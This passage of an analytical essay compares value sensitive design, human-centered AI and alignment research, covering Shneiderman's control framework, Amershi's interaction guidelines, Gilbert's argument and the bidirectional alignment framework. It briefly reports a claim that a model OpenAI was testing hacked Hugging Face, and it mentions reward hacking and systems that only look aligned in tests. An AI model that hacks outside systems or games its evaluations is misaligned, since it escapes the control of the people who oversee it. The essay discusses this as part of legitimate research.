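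Other critics thought VSD already claimed too much. Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche argued in 2009 that values depend on local circumstances, and that researchers should discover them among the people concerned instead of arriving with a list. Alan Borning, who had helped to found VSD, and Michael Muller argued in 2012 that it should tone down its universal claims. They also saw a bias towards Western, liberal and civic values.

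The text around the list gives some support to the charge of bias. Property and informed consent each have an entry, while harmony, devotion and kindness appear only in a sentence about what a longer list might include. Friedman and colleagues hold that some values are universal but take different forms. They give the example of Inuit families, whose customs protect privacy inside an igloo without separate rooms. They add that the more abstractly researchers describe a value, the more universal it will look. Abstraction makes the claim of universality easier to defend but less useful to a designer, who has to build something concrete.

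Friedman and colleagues treat the claim that certain values are universal as empirical, not philosophical. It therefore cannot answer Manders-Huits's objection, because a value that everyone holds might still be a bad one. The Public Sphere Project's *value sensitive design* makes the stronger claim that values such as human dignity and justice have moral standing whether or not a particular person or group upholds them. Because this claim is philosophical, it needs a philosophical argument to support it.

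### How VSD researchers replied

Friedman and Hendry answer both groups by leaving the choice of ethics to each project. One team may draw on Buddhist principles and another on care ethics, which gives moral weight to relationships and dependence. They cite Aimee van Wynsberghe, who used VSD with care ethics, and Cummings, who used it with just war theory. Researchers who start from local values must explain what is ethical about them. Friedman and Hendry also regard stakeholder analysis as a safeguard, since it gives moral standing to everyone a technology affects.

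They concede that listing some values privileges those values and the groups who recognize themselves in them, but argue that listing none would force every team to start from scratch and miss a chance to get engineers to take any values seriously. They reprint all thirteen values and doubt that anyone will ever settle the underlying debate.

This is a sensible way to run a research community, but it gives Manders-Huits only part of what she wanted. Two teams could follow VSD carefully, choose different ethical theories and build opposite things. Whether that is a defect depends on what one expects of VSD. Brey (2009) classes it as an approach within computer science rather than ethics. Such an approach can reasonably take its ethical theory from elsewhere, provided the team says which theory it uses.

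Later researchers have mostly moved towards discovering which values matter in each setting. Liao and Muller asked volunteers to finish a story about parents choosing the traits of a robot nanny, so that the values would come from participants. They tried this with only six individuals and a short group workshop. For *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, Kwon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) had eight Korean Christians keep a diary of their prayers for two weeks and interviewed them before and after. The researchers identified four values: authenticity, self-improvement, serenity and community. They then showed 21 people designs for four AI prayer aids. Many felt that the mere presence of AI made prayer less authentic, meaning less of a genuine connection to the divine.

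Serenity is close to "calmness" on the list, but authenticity is not on it. A team that worked only from the list could have built a private, accessible prayer app that its users found hollow. Kwon and colleagues conclude that designers should treat not using AI as a legitimate choice. Their study is good evidence for local discovery in a case where few outsiders would dispute what the participants value. It would help less with the nurse, who has told the same app one day that she wants to sleep and another day that she wants to keep watching.

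### Value taxonomies for language models

Researchers who study values in language models must also choose which list of values to use. Kim and colleagues combine four. Two come from psychology: Schwartz's theory and Moral Foundations Theory, which traces moral judgements to a few basic concerns such as fairness. The other two are the British philosopher W. D. Ross's list of duties, such as keeping promises, and the jurist Karel Vasak's classification of human rights. Seven language models classified each text under these schemes by vote, and people decided the cases that the vote did not settle. The finished inventory has 158 duties, 142 values and 107 rights.

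Using four theories makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but it does not justify the selection. Someone could ask why it includes Ross but not Confucius, much as Borning and Muller questioned VSD's list. The same question applies to a taxonomy of 69 values that other alignment researchers built on Schwartz. Manders-Huits's objection also applies to the mixture of theories, because Schwartz describes what people care about, whereas Ross makes claims about what they owe one another. Kim and colleagues represent both in a single mathematical space, where a text's position reflects which values it expresses but not whether anyone ought to act on them.

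They leave that decision to whoever steers the model, who picks the values and how strongly its answers should express them. The system can also infer a profile of values from what a person or group has written. Kim and colleagues tested such profiles on OpinionQA, a set of questions from American opinion polls. In the religion category, one model's accuracy in predicting answers rose from 44.5% to 57.4%. This is evidence that a profile can help predict what people will say. An assistant that built a profile from the nurse's midnight messages might well infer a good deal of hedonism, and if it followed that profile, it would keep offering videos.

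## Human-centered AI and its distance from alignment research

An assistant that worked out the nurse's values from her midnight messages would be making decisions on her behalf. Advocates of human-centered AI (HCAI) would first ask whether she can, for example, see its profile of her, correct it and make the app stop at eleven. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) argues that giving users more control over recommender systems could make them more satisfied and limit abuse by outsiders. Alignment researchers also worry about people losing control of AI, but the two groups have mostly not worked together.

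### One name for three activities

HCAI's advocates agree that AI should serve people and stay under their control, but they describe this goal in different ways. *On some Foundational Aspects of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compares several of these descriptions. Wei Xu wants systems to behave in ways people find intuitive. Shneiderman wants designers to combine AI algorithms with human-centered design. Frank and Virginia Dignum want AI to take account of the social environment it works in. The hospital's note-drafting assistant could meet Xu's goal because doctors find it easy to use, but still fall short of the Dignums' goal because it leaves out what the night nurse needs to know.

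*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), an overview of the field, lists aligning AI with human values as one of several HCAI strategies, along with explainable AI and computer models of human thinking. This classification would make alignment research a branch of HCAI.

People use the name "human-centered AI" for three things. Shneiderman's work is a design theory about what designers should aim for. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) have a research programme in which they study how people use AI products and write guidance for building them. Universities, governments and companies also use "human-centered" as a label for institutes, laws and products. It helps to distinguish these uses because a study that supports a design guideline is not evidence for a company's claim that its new model is human-centered.

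### Control and automation as separate axes

Shneiderman's theory starts from an objection to a ten-level scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help, at level 5 it carries out a suggestion if a person approves, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. The US Society of Automotive Engineers ranks self-driving cars on a similar scale. On both scales, more automation always means less human control.

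Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate axes, so a design can be high on both. For example, the automation in a phone camera gives the user more control over the photograph. The camera sets the focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands, while the user sees the picture before taking it and can touch the screen to focus on a friend's face instead of the bush in front of it.

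Shneiderman works through all four combinations of the two axes for one case, pain relief for patients who are seriously ill or recovering from surgery.

| Combination | Everyday examples | Pain-relief design |
|---|---|---|
| Low automation, low human control | Clock, mousetrap, land mine | A drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine at regular intervals |
| High automation, low human control | Airbag, pacemaker | A machine chooses the dose from body sensors, activity and the time of day |
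| Low automation, high human control | Bicycle, piano | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, with a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes to prevent overdoses |
| High automation, high human control | Elevator, phone camera | The patient squeezes a trigger, software picks a safe dose and explains the limits, and a control center monitors hundreds of pumps |

The sensors of the machine that chooses the dose alone cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. Shneiderman therefore prefers the last design, and he recommends the same combination for most complex tasks that people do not yet understand well. He makes exceptions for airbags, which have to open before the driver could decide anything, and for activities such as playing the piano for pleasure, which people want to do themselves.

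He also warns against both too much automation and too much human control. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic flight-control system depended on a single sensor, and Boeing left the system out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. Too much human control can also be deadly, so some railways have systems that stop drivers from taking curves too fast.

The framework is less exact than its axes suggest. Shneiderman supports it with examples and leaves objective measures of control and autonomy to future work. In his examples, "control" covers both choosing a result and directing how it comes about. A pianist controls every note, while an elevator passenger picks a floor but has no say in the speed or in which car arrives. Shneiderman still counts the elevator as high human control because the passenger gets what she asked for. If control meant only directing the process, the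 elevator would rank as low on human control as the airbag. The ambiguity matters more for agents, which choose many of their own steps.

Later writers have used the framework to assess existing systems. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) places high-speed trading algorithms without human oversight in the region of high autonomy and low control, because they could destabilize a market before any trader reacts. Shneiderman also discusses such crashes but is a little less concerned about them, because market managers with good logs can often repair the damage. In his view, the amount of control people need depends partly on whether they can undo a mistake.

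### Tools rather than teammates

Many AI researchers describe their systems as partners or collaborators. Shneiderman objects that "computers are not teammates", for three main reasons.

The simplest argument against modeling AI on a human colleague is that people and computers have different strengths. A designer who does this may neglect what computers do unusually well, such as processing data from many sensors or displaying a lot of information at once.

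His second reason concerns responsibility. A doctor who thinks of note-drafting software as a tool knows that if it invents a heart examination and she signs the note, the mistake is hers, the developer's or the hospital's. If she thinks of it as a junior colleague, she may feel that some of the blame belongs to the software, which cannot bear any.

He also draws on decades of automation research, including Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work. People who supervise an autonomous machine have to work harder to monitor it because they are unsure what it will do next, and they often perform worse as a result.

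Shneiderman instead proposes an interface that continuously shows the user what is happening, lets her act in small, reversible steps, and reports progress and completion. He adds requirements for the organizations around the software: audit trails for reviewing failures, managers who welcome reports of problems, and independent oversight by regulators, auditors or insurers.

The argument from monitoring also counts against tools. Shneiderman concedes that people lose skills they will need when automation fails, and find it hard to stay vigilant when they rarely have to act. The hospital could buy an assistant with excellent controls and, a year later, find its doctors signing notes without reading them. The design would have the same position on his chart, but the doctors would have much less control in practice.

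### Eighteen guidelines and how researchers tested them

The HCI research programme has produced more specific advice. The best-known example is *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), by a team mostly at Microsoft. The team collected 168 candidate recommendations from industry, the press and academic papers, and sorted them into 35 concepts. They then dropped any that were too vague ("build trust"), too specific to one kind of product, or not really about AI, which left 20.

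Eleven team members each spent an hour looking for cases where 13 products or features followed or broke these guidelines. The team merged, split and deleted guidelines until it had 18. Each is a short instruction that a designer can check by looking at the interface. For instance, guideline 2 is to make clear how well the system can do what it does, and guideline 9 is to make the system easy to correct.

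For the main study, the team recruited 49 people with experience in HCI and asked each to inspect a feature of a popular product. The 20 products came from ten categories, including email, navigation and music. After cleaning the data, the team had 785 responses: 313 in which a product followed a guideline, 277 in which it broke one, 89 neutral cases and 106 in which the participant thought the guideline did not apply. The products broke the guidelines nearly as often as they followed them. Explanations were a particular weakness. One participant had no idea why a shopping site was recommending something to her and wondered if it was just trying to sell her things.

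Participants found the guidelines on social norms and social bias the least clear, and often disagreed about whether they applied. One thought a navigation app could not be biased, while another pointed out that its walking times assumed a healthy user. Amershi and colleagues conclude that a team may need a diverse group of evaluators to notice such problems. The VSD researchers in the plaza study similarly advised including women.

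The team rewrote nine guidelines after the study and asked 11 more experts to compare the old and new wording. The experts preferred the new version in every case but one, though five of them still had trouble telling guideline 1 (what the system can do) from guideline 2.

These tests are good evidence that designers can understand the guidelines and find examples of them, but weaker evidence that the guidelines matter. The team paid participants up to $20 extra depending on how many examples they documented with screenshots, and nobody tested whether following the guidelines leads to a better product. Participants also came from mailing lists at one large software company, although 11 were interns from universities around the world.

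The guidelines cover only part of what determines how an AI system affects people. Amershi and colleagues acknowledge that a product could follow all 18 and still seriously harm someone's livelihood. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) report that designers often join an AI project after others have settled its purpose, and that guidelines from large technology companies give them little help in choosing the right problem. A designer at the hospital could make the notes easy to correct without getting to ask whether the clinic should record its patients.

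Amershi and colleagues also left out advice about decisions that developers make inside the model. For example, they dropped a recommendation to be especially conservative at the beginning, because nobody can check it by inspecting an interface. Alignment researchers work mainly on decisions of this kind, so the guidelines cover little of their work.

### From a Stanford institute to "humanist superintelligence"

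HCAI's institutional history begins in earnest at Stanford. In Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019), the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy trace their institute to a 2016 conversation in Li's driveway. Li worried that nearly all the people building AI came from mathematics, computer science and engineering, and that very few were women or members of underrepresented groups. The institute opened in March 2019, with about 50 research projects already under way and plans for an executive education programme and a "Congressional Bootcamp".

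Li and Etchemendy set out three principles: researchers should study AI's impact on people and guide its development accordingly, AI should augment people instead of replacing them, and AI should become as subtle and nuanced as human intelligence. Shneiderman would agree with the first two. The third is harder to reconcile with his theory, which assumes that computers differ from people and that designers should take advantage of the differences. Two of the main sources of HCAI thus disagree about whether AI should become more like people.

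The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, uses similar language. One of its stated purposes is to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, and according to its preamble, AI should serve as a tool for people and increase their well-being. The wording resembles Shneiderman's, but that alone is not evidence that he influenced it.

AI developers now use the human-centered label for their most ambitious projects. In November 2025 Microsoft formed a team to build what its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, calls humanist superintelligence. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human performance at all tasks. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) promises a version that remains "subordinate" and "controllable", has limited autonomy and concentrates on particular fields such as medicine. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described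 this as a plan for safer, more human-centered models. Microsoft also had a commercial reason for the timing, because its agreement with OpenAI had previously barred it from pursuing human-level AI of its own and capped the size of the models it could train (Fortune, 2025).

Microsoft describes its goal as AI that, in Suleyman's words, "amplifies human potential, not replaces it", which is very close to Stanford's second principle. But his 2025 essay mentions no design research, and he departs from Shneiderman on two points. He wants to give everyone an AI companion that serves as a sounding board and helps them feel supported, whereas Shneiderman criticized IBM for suggesting that a system should form an emotional bond with its user. Suleyman has also since written that Microsoft will "happily trade some autonomy for control", according to Tom's Guide's *If this is how AI is developed*.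 Shneiderman wants designers to stop assuming that this trade-off is necessary. Suleyman may be right about superintelligence, since nobody has shown how to build one that combines high automation with high human control, but his position draws little on HCAI as a design theory.

### How wide the split is

Most alignment research is part of AI safety, a field that also covers robustness and the risk of catastrophe. Researchers in AI ethics focus on harms that AI is already causing, such as discrimination. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure the distance between safety and ethics by examining which researchers write papers together.

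The study started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. A paper counted as "pure" if it matched keywords for only one of the two subjects. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, were mixed.

Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same field. If researchers had chosen collaborators regardless of field, the figure would have been roughly 50%, so the preference is strong. But the network includes only authors with at least two papers, and 51% of those had a mixed record. The separate figures for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%) combine to exactly 83.1% if the mixed authors are ignored. The 83.1% figure therefore appears to describe only specialists and to leave out about half of the authors in the network, who are the most likely to connect the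 two fields.

Roytburg and Miller also call the connections between the fields fragile. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths from a safety author to an ethics author, but the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the field labels at random. Most of this concentration therefore comes from a few people having many co-authors, whatever they write about. The share of safety-ethics pairs within five co-authorship steps of each other is more informative. It was 16.9%, against 21.5% with shuffled labels. The two fields are therefore further apart than chance would put them, but by less than the headline figure suggests.

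The study does not settle how far HCI is from alignment research. It includes FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability that attracts some HCI researchers, but neither CHI nor CSCW, two of HCI's main conferences. It also counts only co-authorship, so it would miss an alignment researcher who reads design papers and uses their methods.

### Why the communities work apart

One cause is that the two fields study different problems. The HCI participants who inspected Amershi's guidelines looked at products that people already used. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about AI that could escape human control and destroy humanity. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned these worries into technical problems that researchers could study, including reward hacking and scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks where people cannot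 easily check its work).

The problems require different evidence. An HCI researcher can watch a doctor use the note-drafting assistant. Safety researchers cannot interview the users of a system that does not exist yet, so they run benchmarks and attack current models to find out how those models fail. A usability study may miss behaviour that appears only under attack, and researchers cannot tell from a benchmark score whether doctors have stopped reading the notes.

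HCI researchers publish at CHI and CSCW, while alignment researchers mostly publish at machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR. Some researchers want to bring the two groups together. Shen and colleagues report that in 2025 a workshop on bidirectional alignment at ICLR received over 100 submissions, and a session at CHI drew over 100 people.

Money probably contributes to the split, but the evidence for this is thinner. The US National Science Foundation has a programme for human-centered computing. SiliconANGLE's *Stanford launches ambitious new AI institute co-led by former Google exec* (2019) reported that leading figures in the technology industry were backing the Stanford institute. Roytburg and Miller write that effective altruism, a movement that gives high priority to preventing human extinction, has shaped much of AI safety's direction. They mention separate funding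 streams as a cause of the split but do not measure them. Technology companies such as Microsoft also fund work on both sides, so funding cannot explain all of the split.

Ethics researchers say that speculation about future catastrophe takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is harming now, many of them from marginalized groups. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. Engineers reply that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague for anyone to build into a model (the scoping argument). This reply is weaker against HCI than against ethics in general, because Amershi and colleagues removed vague principles for much the same reason, and the VSD team that redesigned Mozilla turned "informed consent" into working software. Roytburg and Miller suggest that these disagreements underlie the split, but co-authorship data cannot confirm this.

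### Gilbert's claim that alignment is human-centered computing

The two sides were in contact before anyone organized workshops on bidirectional alignment. In December 2021 Batya Friedman joined an online discussion with Brian Christian, whose book *The Alignment Problem* had introduced many general readers to the subject. Delft Design for Values Institute's *Session with Batya Friedman* (2023) lists the three propositions they discussed: that VSD has a clear enough concept of value to serve as a target for alignment, that adopting VSD would solve the main practical difficulty in making alignment part of engineering, and that no reliable measure shows whether a technology has been aligned with a value. More than 50 people attended. The event shows that VSD's founder was engaging with alignment by 2021, but it is weak evidence of influence, because Christian is a journalist, the other two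 panellists came from AI ethics and policy, and the institute's account records no conclusions.

Two years later, *Interactive AI Alignment* (2023) combined ideas from both literatures. It divides alignment into agreeing with a user on what the AI should produce, agreeing on how to produce it, and helping the user check the result. It relates these parts to Donald Norman's older account of the gulfs between what a person intends and what a machine lets her do and understand.

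Gilbert (2024), in *HCC Is All You Need*, goes much further and claims that alignment is simply a type of human-centered computing (HCC), a field that includes HCI. His argument takes up about a page:

1. Researchers in universities and industry now use "alignment" for making AI respect human intentions and values.
2. The broader goal is to bring a complex technology into line with what people want it to do.
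3. HCC has pursued this goal for over 40 years, with its own conferences, journals and public funding.
4. Alignment is therefore a part of HCC, and should use its theories and methods instead of reinventing them under new names.

Gilbert limits the claim to what he calls the sensible kind of alignment. He sets aside an older use of the word, which he associates with "AGI and crypto researchers/enthusiasts/grifters". He then restates his argument as an equation, partly to tease a field that expects one:

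{(AI, L) : L ∈ 𝓛, AI ∈ arg min over AI′ of ∫ L(AI′, h) dh} ⊂ HCC

Here h is something people want, and L measures how badly a system satisfies it. The integral adds up these losses over everything people want, and "arg min" selects the systems with the lowest total. Gilbert claims that finding such systems, for any reasonable choice of L, belongs to HCC.

Gilbert's case is strong on the choice of h and L. HCC researchers have long studied whose wishes count, how to discover them, how stable they are and whether people can help with the design. Gilbert cites Friedman and Hendry's book on VSD among the works on finding out what people want. A developer who collects preference data from contractors without considering the patient is repeating a mistake that this literature could have prevented. However, the equation adds up everyone's losses as if they were comparable, a problem that HCC researchers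 know well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject that assumption even for the conflicting values of one person.

An alignment researcher's strongest reply concerns "arg min". Sharing a goal with HCC does not mean that HCC's methods are enough to reach it. Even if HCC researchers discovered exactly what everyone wants, developers would still have to train a system that pursues it, and to tell that system apart from one that only looks right in tests. This is the inner alignment problem. Similarly, studying passengers can tell an elevator engineer where to put the buttons and how long people will wait, but she needs other knowledge to stop the car from falling when a cable breaks.

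The worry about oversight is present even in the alignment research Gilbert accepts, which weakens the possible reply that loss of control belongs to the kind of alignment he set aside. His own example of sensible alignment is a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and colleagues on learning reward functions from users. They propose training AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, because they expect some tasks to become too hard for people to judge alone.

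Recent events have also made the problem less speculative. CBS News' *AI doesn't have rights or feelings* recounts that a model OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Better interviews with users would probably not have prevented this. Suleyman, who is as committed to the human-centered label as anyone, wrote in 2025 that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how people could contain and align a system that keeps getting smarter than they are. He is a developer with a product to promote, but this admission does not help him promote it.

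HCC can help here through Shneiderman's audit trails, interlocks and independent oversight, which are meant for machines that fail in ways their designers did not expect and would be useful whatever the cause. These safeguards limit the damage a system can do and help people discover it, but they do not change the goals the system has learned. Gilbert's list of questions that HCC has worked on includes none about how to identify those goals.

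## What bidirectional frameworks owe to design research

Hua Shen and her co-authors already cite Gilbert's argument in their 2024 preprint on bidirectional alignment, where they also thank him for his feedback. Gilbert cites Friedman and Hendry's book, so the framework is at most two citations away from VSD. It is harder to establish whether the two are more closely connected. The framework came out of a literature review, which could only draw on papers its search covered.

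### How 34,213 papers became 411

The team started with 34,213 papers, mostly from January 2019 to January 2024 and largely from the main conferences on human-computer interaction, language processing and machine learning. A keyword search of titles and abstracts reduced these to 2,136. The team then kept the 411 that could help answer at least one of six questions, such as which values developers had aligned AI models with, or how they had adapted AI to different groups. The team concentrated on language models and English text, and left out voice assistants, robots, games and self-driving cars.

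Shen annotated all 411 papers. Twelve colleagues divided the same papers among themselves, with HCI specialists taking the HCI papers, so two people coded each one. Shen drafted a framework from these codes and the others revised it. Two authors then independently sorted each paper into the finished framework.

The coders agreed 78% of the time, without any correction for chance. Their coding was less consistent than in the plaza study, where agreement was higher even after such a correction. It is good enough to reveal large gaps in the research but probably not small ones.

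The framework breaks its four research questions into eleven narrower ones.

| Direction | Research question | Narrower questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI-to-human | Which values matter, and how do people specify them? | Which values have researchers aligned AI with? How can people specify values during development? |
| AI-to-human | How can developers build these values in? | How can they add general values, customize AI for particular people, evaluate the result, and build platforms that support this work? |
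| Human-to-AI | How do people learn to perceive, explain and criticise AI? | How do they come to understand AI? How do they think critically about it? |
| Human-to-AI | How do people and societies change what they do? | How do people work with AI in different roles? How does AI affect them? How can researchers assess these effects? |

### Sixty-nine values

To sort the papers by value, the team built a list starting from Schwartz's theory. It preferred this theory to alternatives such as Moral Foundations Theory mainly because the theory is meant to apply across cultures. The other main reason was a convention from machine learning, since researchers in language processing already accepted the theory.

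The researchers then extracted every value studied in the 411 papers, merged different names for the same value (such as "capability" and "competence"), and placed the results under Schwartz's ten types. Some things people want from AI as a tool did not fit, so the researchers added two types, usability and human-likeness. The taxonomy has 69 values in 12 types.

It gives an example paper for only 40 of the 69 values. All nine values under self-direction have one, including privacy and curiosity, but only one of the seven under security does. Some of these gaps may come from labelling, since the team marks health as unstudied but elsewhere cites a paper on a mental health chatbot. Loyalty and protecting the environment also lack examples, and the team describes both as important values that others have neglected.

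Privacy, fairness, accountability and politeness appear in both this taxonomy and VSD's list, under slightly different names. This is weak evidence of a connection, because almost anyone listing what people want from technology would include them. A more informative difference is that the taxonomy omits informed consent, which Friedman's group worked out in unusual detail. A hospital that used the taxonomy to plan the note-drafting assistant would find entries for accuracy and privacy, but none that prompted it to check whether patients had agreed to the recording.

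Autonomy is on both lists with different meanings. In VSD, it means a person's ability to decide and act in pursuit of their own goals. The taxonomy places it under human-likeness, and the example paper describes a platform for simulating humanlike software agents, so there it seems to be mainly a property of the AI. Human-likeness is an odd inclusion among the "desired values for AI tools" if the framework descends from HCAI, because Shneiderman's main complaint is that designers model their tools on people.

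### What the review found missing

The team counted how many papers dealt with each part of the framework and identified three neglected areas in the AI-to-human direction.

The first is how people communicate their values. Most studies used explicit feedback, such as ratings, rankings or written principles. Few used implicit feedback, which researchers infer from behaviour. For example, the sentences a doctor deletes from a draft note can reveal what the doctor wants. Simulated feedback, in which a program stands in for a person, was also rare. The team regards both as opportunities, but a VSD researcher would be less troubled by the shortage of simulated feedback, because it takes less effort only by leaving out the people whose values are being studied.

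The review also found that researchers had concentrated on training. They had done much less to adjust a model's values while people are using it, or to involve users and other stakeholders in customizing it. Involving stakeholders in customization is the closest thing to VSD in the AI-to-human direction.

The third neglected area is evaluation by people. Automatic tests were much more common, presumably because they are cheaper and easier to repeat.

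The review also compares how the two fields collect feedback. Machine-learning researchers mostly ask for ratings and rankings during training, whereas HCI researchers also work with sketches, images and information about a person's location. The fields also use feedback differently. Machine-learning researchers would use a doctor's corrections to a note as training data, while an HCI researcher would be more likely to study them to learn what the doctor was trying to do, and might conclude that the hospital's form was the problem.

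The review's techniques for specifying values don't include interviews. Its conversation category covers people talking to an AI system, not to a researcher. Interviews appear under the fourth research question, as a way to assess what it is like to work with AI. The team also cites a study there by Angie Zhang and colleagues on participatory AI design and stakeholder deliberation. Interviews and deliberation would help decide what to build in a VSD project, whereas in this framework they mostly help evaluate what somebody else has built.

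### Why designers get the other half

This arrangement follows from the team's labels for the two directions. The team calls the AI-to-human direction "AI-centered" because researchers change the AI, and the human-to-AI direction "human-centered" because they study how people understand the AI and adapt to it. Most readers would expect the opposite, because HCAI's advocates use "human-centered" to mean fitting a machine to human values.

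The team also assigns the AI-to-human direction to AI developers and researchers, and the human-to-AI direction to HCI researchers and user experience designers. If people followed this division, design research would contribute mainly after the model was built, through explanations, training courses and monitoring dashboards. Designers at the hospital would teach doctors to spot invented examinations, while the developer's engineers decided what a good note is. Friedman started VSD to change this order of work.

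The labels also suggest why value elicitation appears on both sides of the framework. Designing an interface that draws out someone's values is HCI work, even when the purpose is to fit the AI to people.

The division is not strict, because the team includes several HCI systems in the AI-to-human direction. For example, TaleBrush lets writers steer a story generator by drawing a line, and ConstitutionMaker turns a user's criticisms of a chatbot into written principles. Both give users better ways to tell an AI what they want, but a hospital could adopt either without considering the patient.

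### Looking for Friedman in the references

None of the 243 entries in the preprint's reference list names Batya Friedman or Ben Shneiderman. The list also omits Steven Umbrello and Ibo van de Poel, who have adapted VSD to AI, and Haiyi Zhu, who has applied it to the design of algorithms. No title contains the phrase "value sensitive design".

This could have happened without anyone overlooking VSD. Friedman's best-known early papers predate 2019, and her 2019 book with Hendry would not appear in a search of conference papers. At least 168 of the reviewed papers are missing from the reference list, and some of them may well use VSD. A paper about VSD could have passed the keyword filter on the word "value" alone, although the search terms did not include "stakeholder" or "participatory".

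However, the team also cited work outside the papers it reviewed, including Wiener from 1960 and Schwartz from 1994, because it needed them for its argument. It could have cited Friedman in the same way when it proposed that AI should reflect the perspectives of people affected "directly or indirectly". That idea may come from a 2022 paper in the list, by Advait Deshpande and Helen Sharp, on who the stakeholders of responsible AI systems are. The framework includes these people in its goal but, unlike VSD's stakeholder analysis, has no step for finding them.

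The influence of HCI as a whole is much better documented. Several co-authors, including Jeffrey Bigham and Meredith Ringel Morris, are HCI researchers, and the references include dozens of papers from HCI conferences. The team also modelled its procedure for developing codes on a 2024 CHI paper about AI writing assistants by Mina Lee, Shen and others. But that procedure is for reviewing literature, not for designing technology with the people it affects. The references include two papers Amershi co-wrote but not her guidelines, which are probably the best-known product of the HCI research programme on AI.

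Judging by the preprint, the framework descends from HCI and machine learning, and it resembles VSD and Shneiderman's theory without deriving from them. Some of the preprint's authors have very likely read Friedman, but nothing in the text depends on their having done so.

### From review to position paper

For NeurIPS 2025, Shen and colleagues turned the 2024 review, which mainly classified research and pointed out gaps, into a position paper. They now argue that researchers should state explicitly what they mean by alignment and should treat the relationship between people and AI as one that changes in both directions. They still use the review of over 400 papers to support this argument.

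They also describe the gaps more broadly, as a lack of work on long-term interaction design, human value modelling and mutual understanding. HCI researchers have long studied at least the first of these. The team also worded the second direction a little more gently in 2025, writing of aligning humans "with" AI rather than "to" AI, as they had in 2024.

Shen presented the framework again in December 2025, in a NeurIPS tutorial with Mitchell Gordon, Adam Kalai and Yoshua Bengio. The tutorial slides, *Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Gordon and colleagues, 2025), describe four roles for people: designers who shape a system's objectives, overseers who correct it, collaborators who work with it, and subjects who are vulnerable to its influence. The last role is useful because it includes people who are not in charge of anything. But the patient whose insurer reads the note doesn't fit any of the four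 very well, because she could be harmed without the AI persuading or manipulating her.

For the theory of values, Shen relied on Gabriel's goals and Schwartz again. She also listed several instruments for comparing values across populations, such as the World Values Survey. These can help a developer compare a model's values with those of a country, but they were not designed to find out what the people around one product need from it.

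Gordon's part of the tutorial contains a better example of HCI research changing an AI system. He presented jury learning, a method that he and his colleagues had published at CHI in 2022 and that Shen's team had cited in 2024. They developed it for judgements such as whether an online comment is toxic. Developers usually ask several people to label each comment and train a model on the majority's answer, which hides the minority. Jury learning works differently:

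1. The developer specifies a jury, for example 12 people with a chosen share from each group.
2. The system picks people with those characteristics from among those who labelled the training data.
3. A model predicts how each of them would judge the new comment, using the text, the person's characteristics and their earlier labels.
4. The system combines the predictions into a verdict.
5. It repeats this with other randomly chosen juries of the same composition and takes the median verdict, so that the result depends less on which individuals it happened to pick.

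When participants in a field evaluation composed their own juries, the juries' verdicts differed from an ordinary classifier's on 14% of comments. They differed most often on divisive subjects such as racism and the police, and least often on subjects where people mostly agree, such as weddings or racial slurs.

According to Gordon, every dataset already has an implicit jury, the people who labelled it. Making the developer choose the jury brings a hidden decision about whose judgement counts into the open, which is in the spirit of VSD. But the jurors have to come from the people who labelled the data. If only contractors had compared the hospital's notes, the developer could not form a jury that was half patients. Jurors also give verdicts without reasons, so even with patients on the jury, the developer would learn that they disliked a note but not why.

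### How VSD entered the workshop series

Shen and her collaborators have also promoted the framework through a series of meetings, including a special interest group (a discussion session) they ran at CHI in April 2025. In the accompanying paper, *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier alignment research for being "AI-centered, static, and unidirectional". The criticism is slightly awkward, since "AI-centered" is their own label for half of the framework.

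The keywords of *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* include "value-centered design", which is close to the name of Friedman's method. This suggests that the organizers had begun to present alignment as a design problem. But it is very thin evidence of influence, because a keyword does not show what anyone borrowed or from whom.

Shen also started the ICLR workshop the same year. Holding meetings at a machine-learning conference as well as at CHI gives design research a better chance of reaching the people who train models, though they may not use it.

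The proposal for a CHI 2026 workshop borrows most clearly from design research of all the papers in the series. Shen and colleagues posted it in December 2025, about eighteen months after the first version of the framework. Its title includes "value-centered AI", and it mentions VSD and cites Friedman, neither of which the 2024 preprint does. VSD was therefore added later to this line of work and is not one of its documented starting points.

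The organizers' backgrounds may help explain the addition. In their biographies, Shen and colleagues say Tiffany Knearem studies AI-supported design workflows as well as alignment. But Knearem had also led the HCI side of the original review, so having a researcher with design interests on the team was not enough to bring VSD into the framework in 2024.

In the proposal, VSD comes under alignment objectives, which the review had left to AI developers. A designer who joined the hospital's project on these terms would help decide what makes a good note, and could still teach doctors to check the drafts afterwards.

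## Direct and indirect stakeholders of a general-purpose model

Someone has to decide whom to consult about what makes a good note before the hospital's designer can help define one. The bidirectional framework has no step for this decision, but VSD includes one called stakeholder analysis. Organizations already used such analyses to set a project's scope by listing the people it might affect. Friedman and colleagues extended the analysis to institutions and societies, and they ask designers to justify both whom they consult and whom they leave out.

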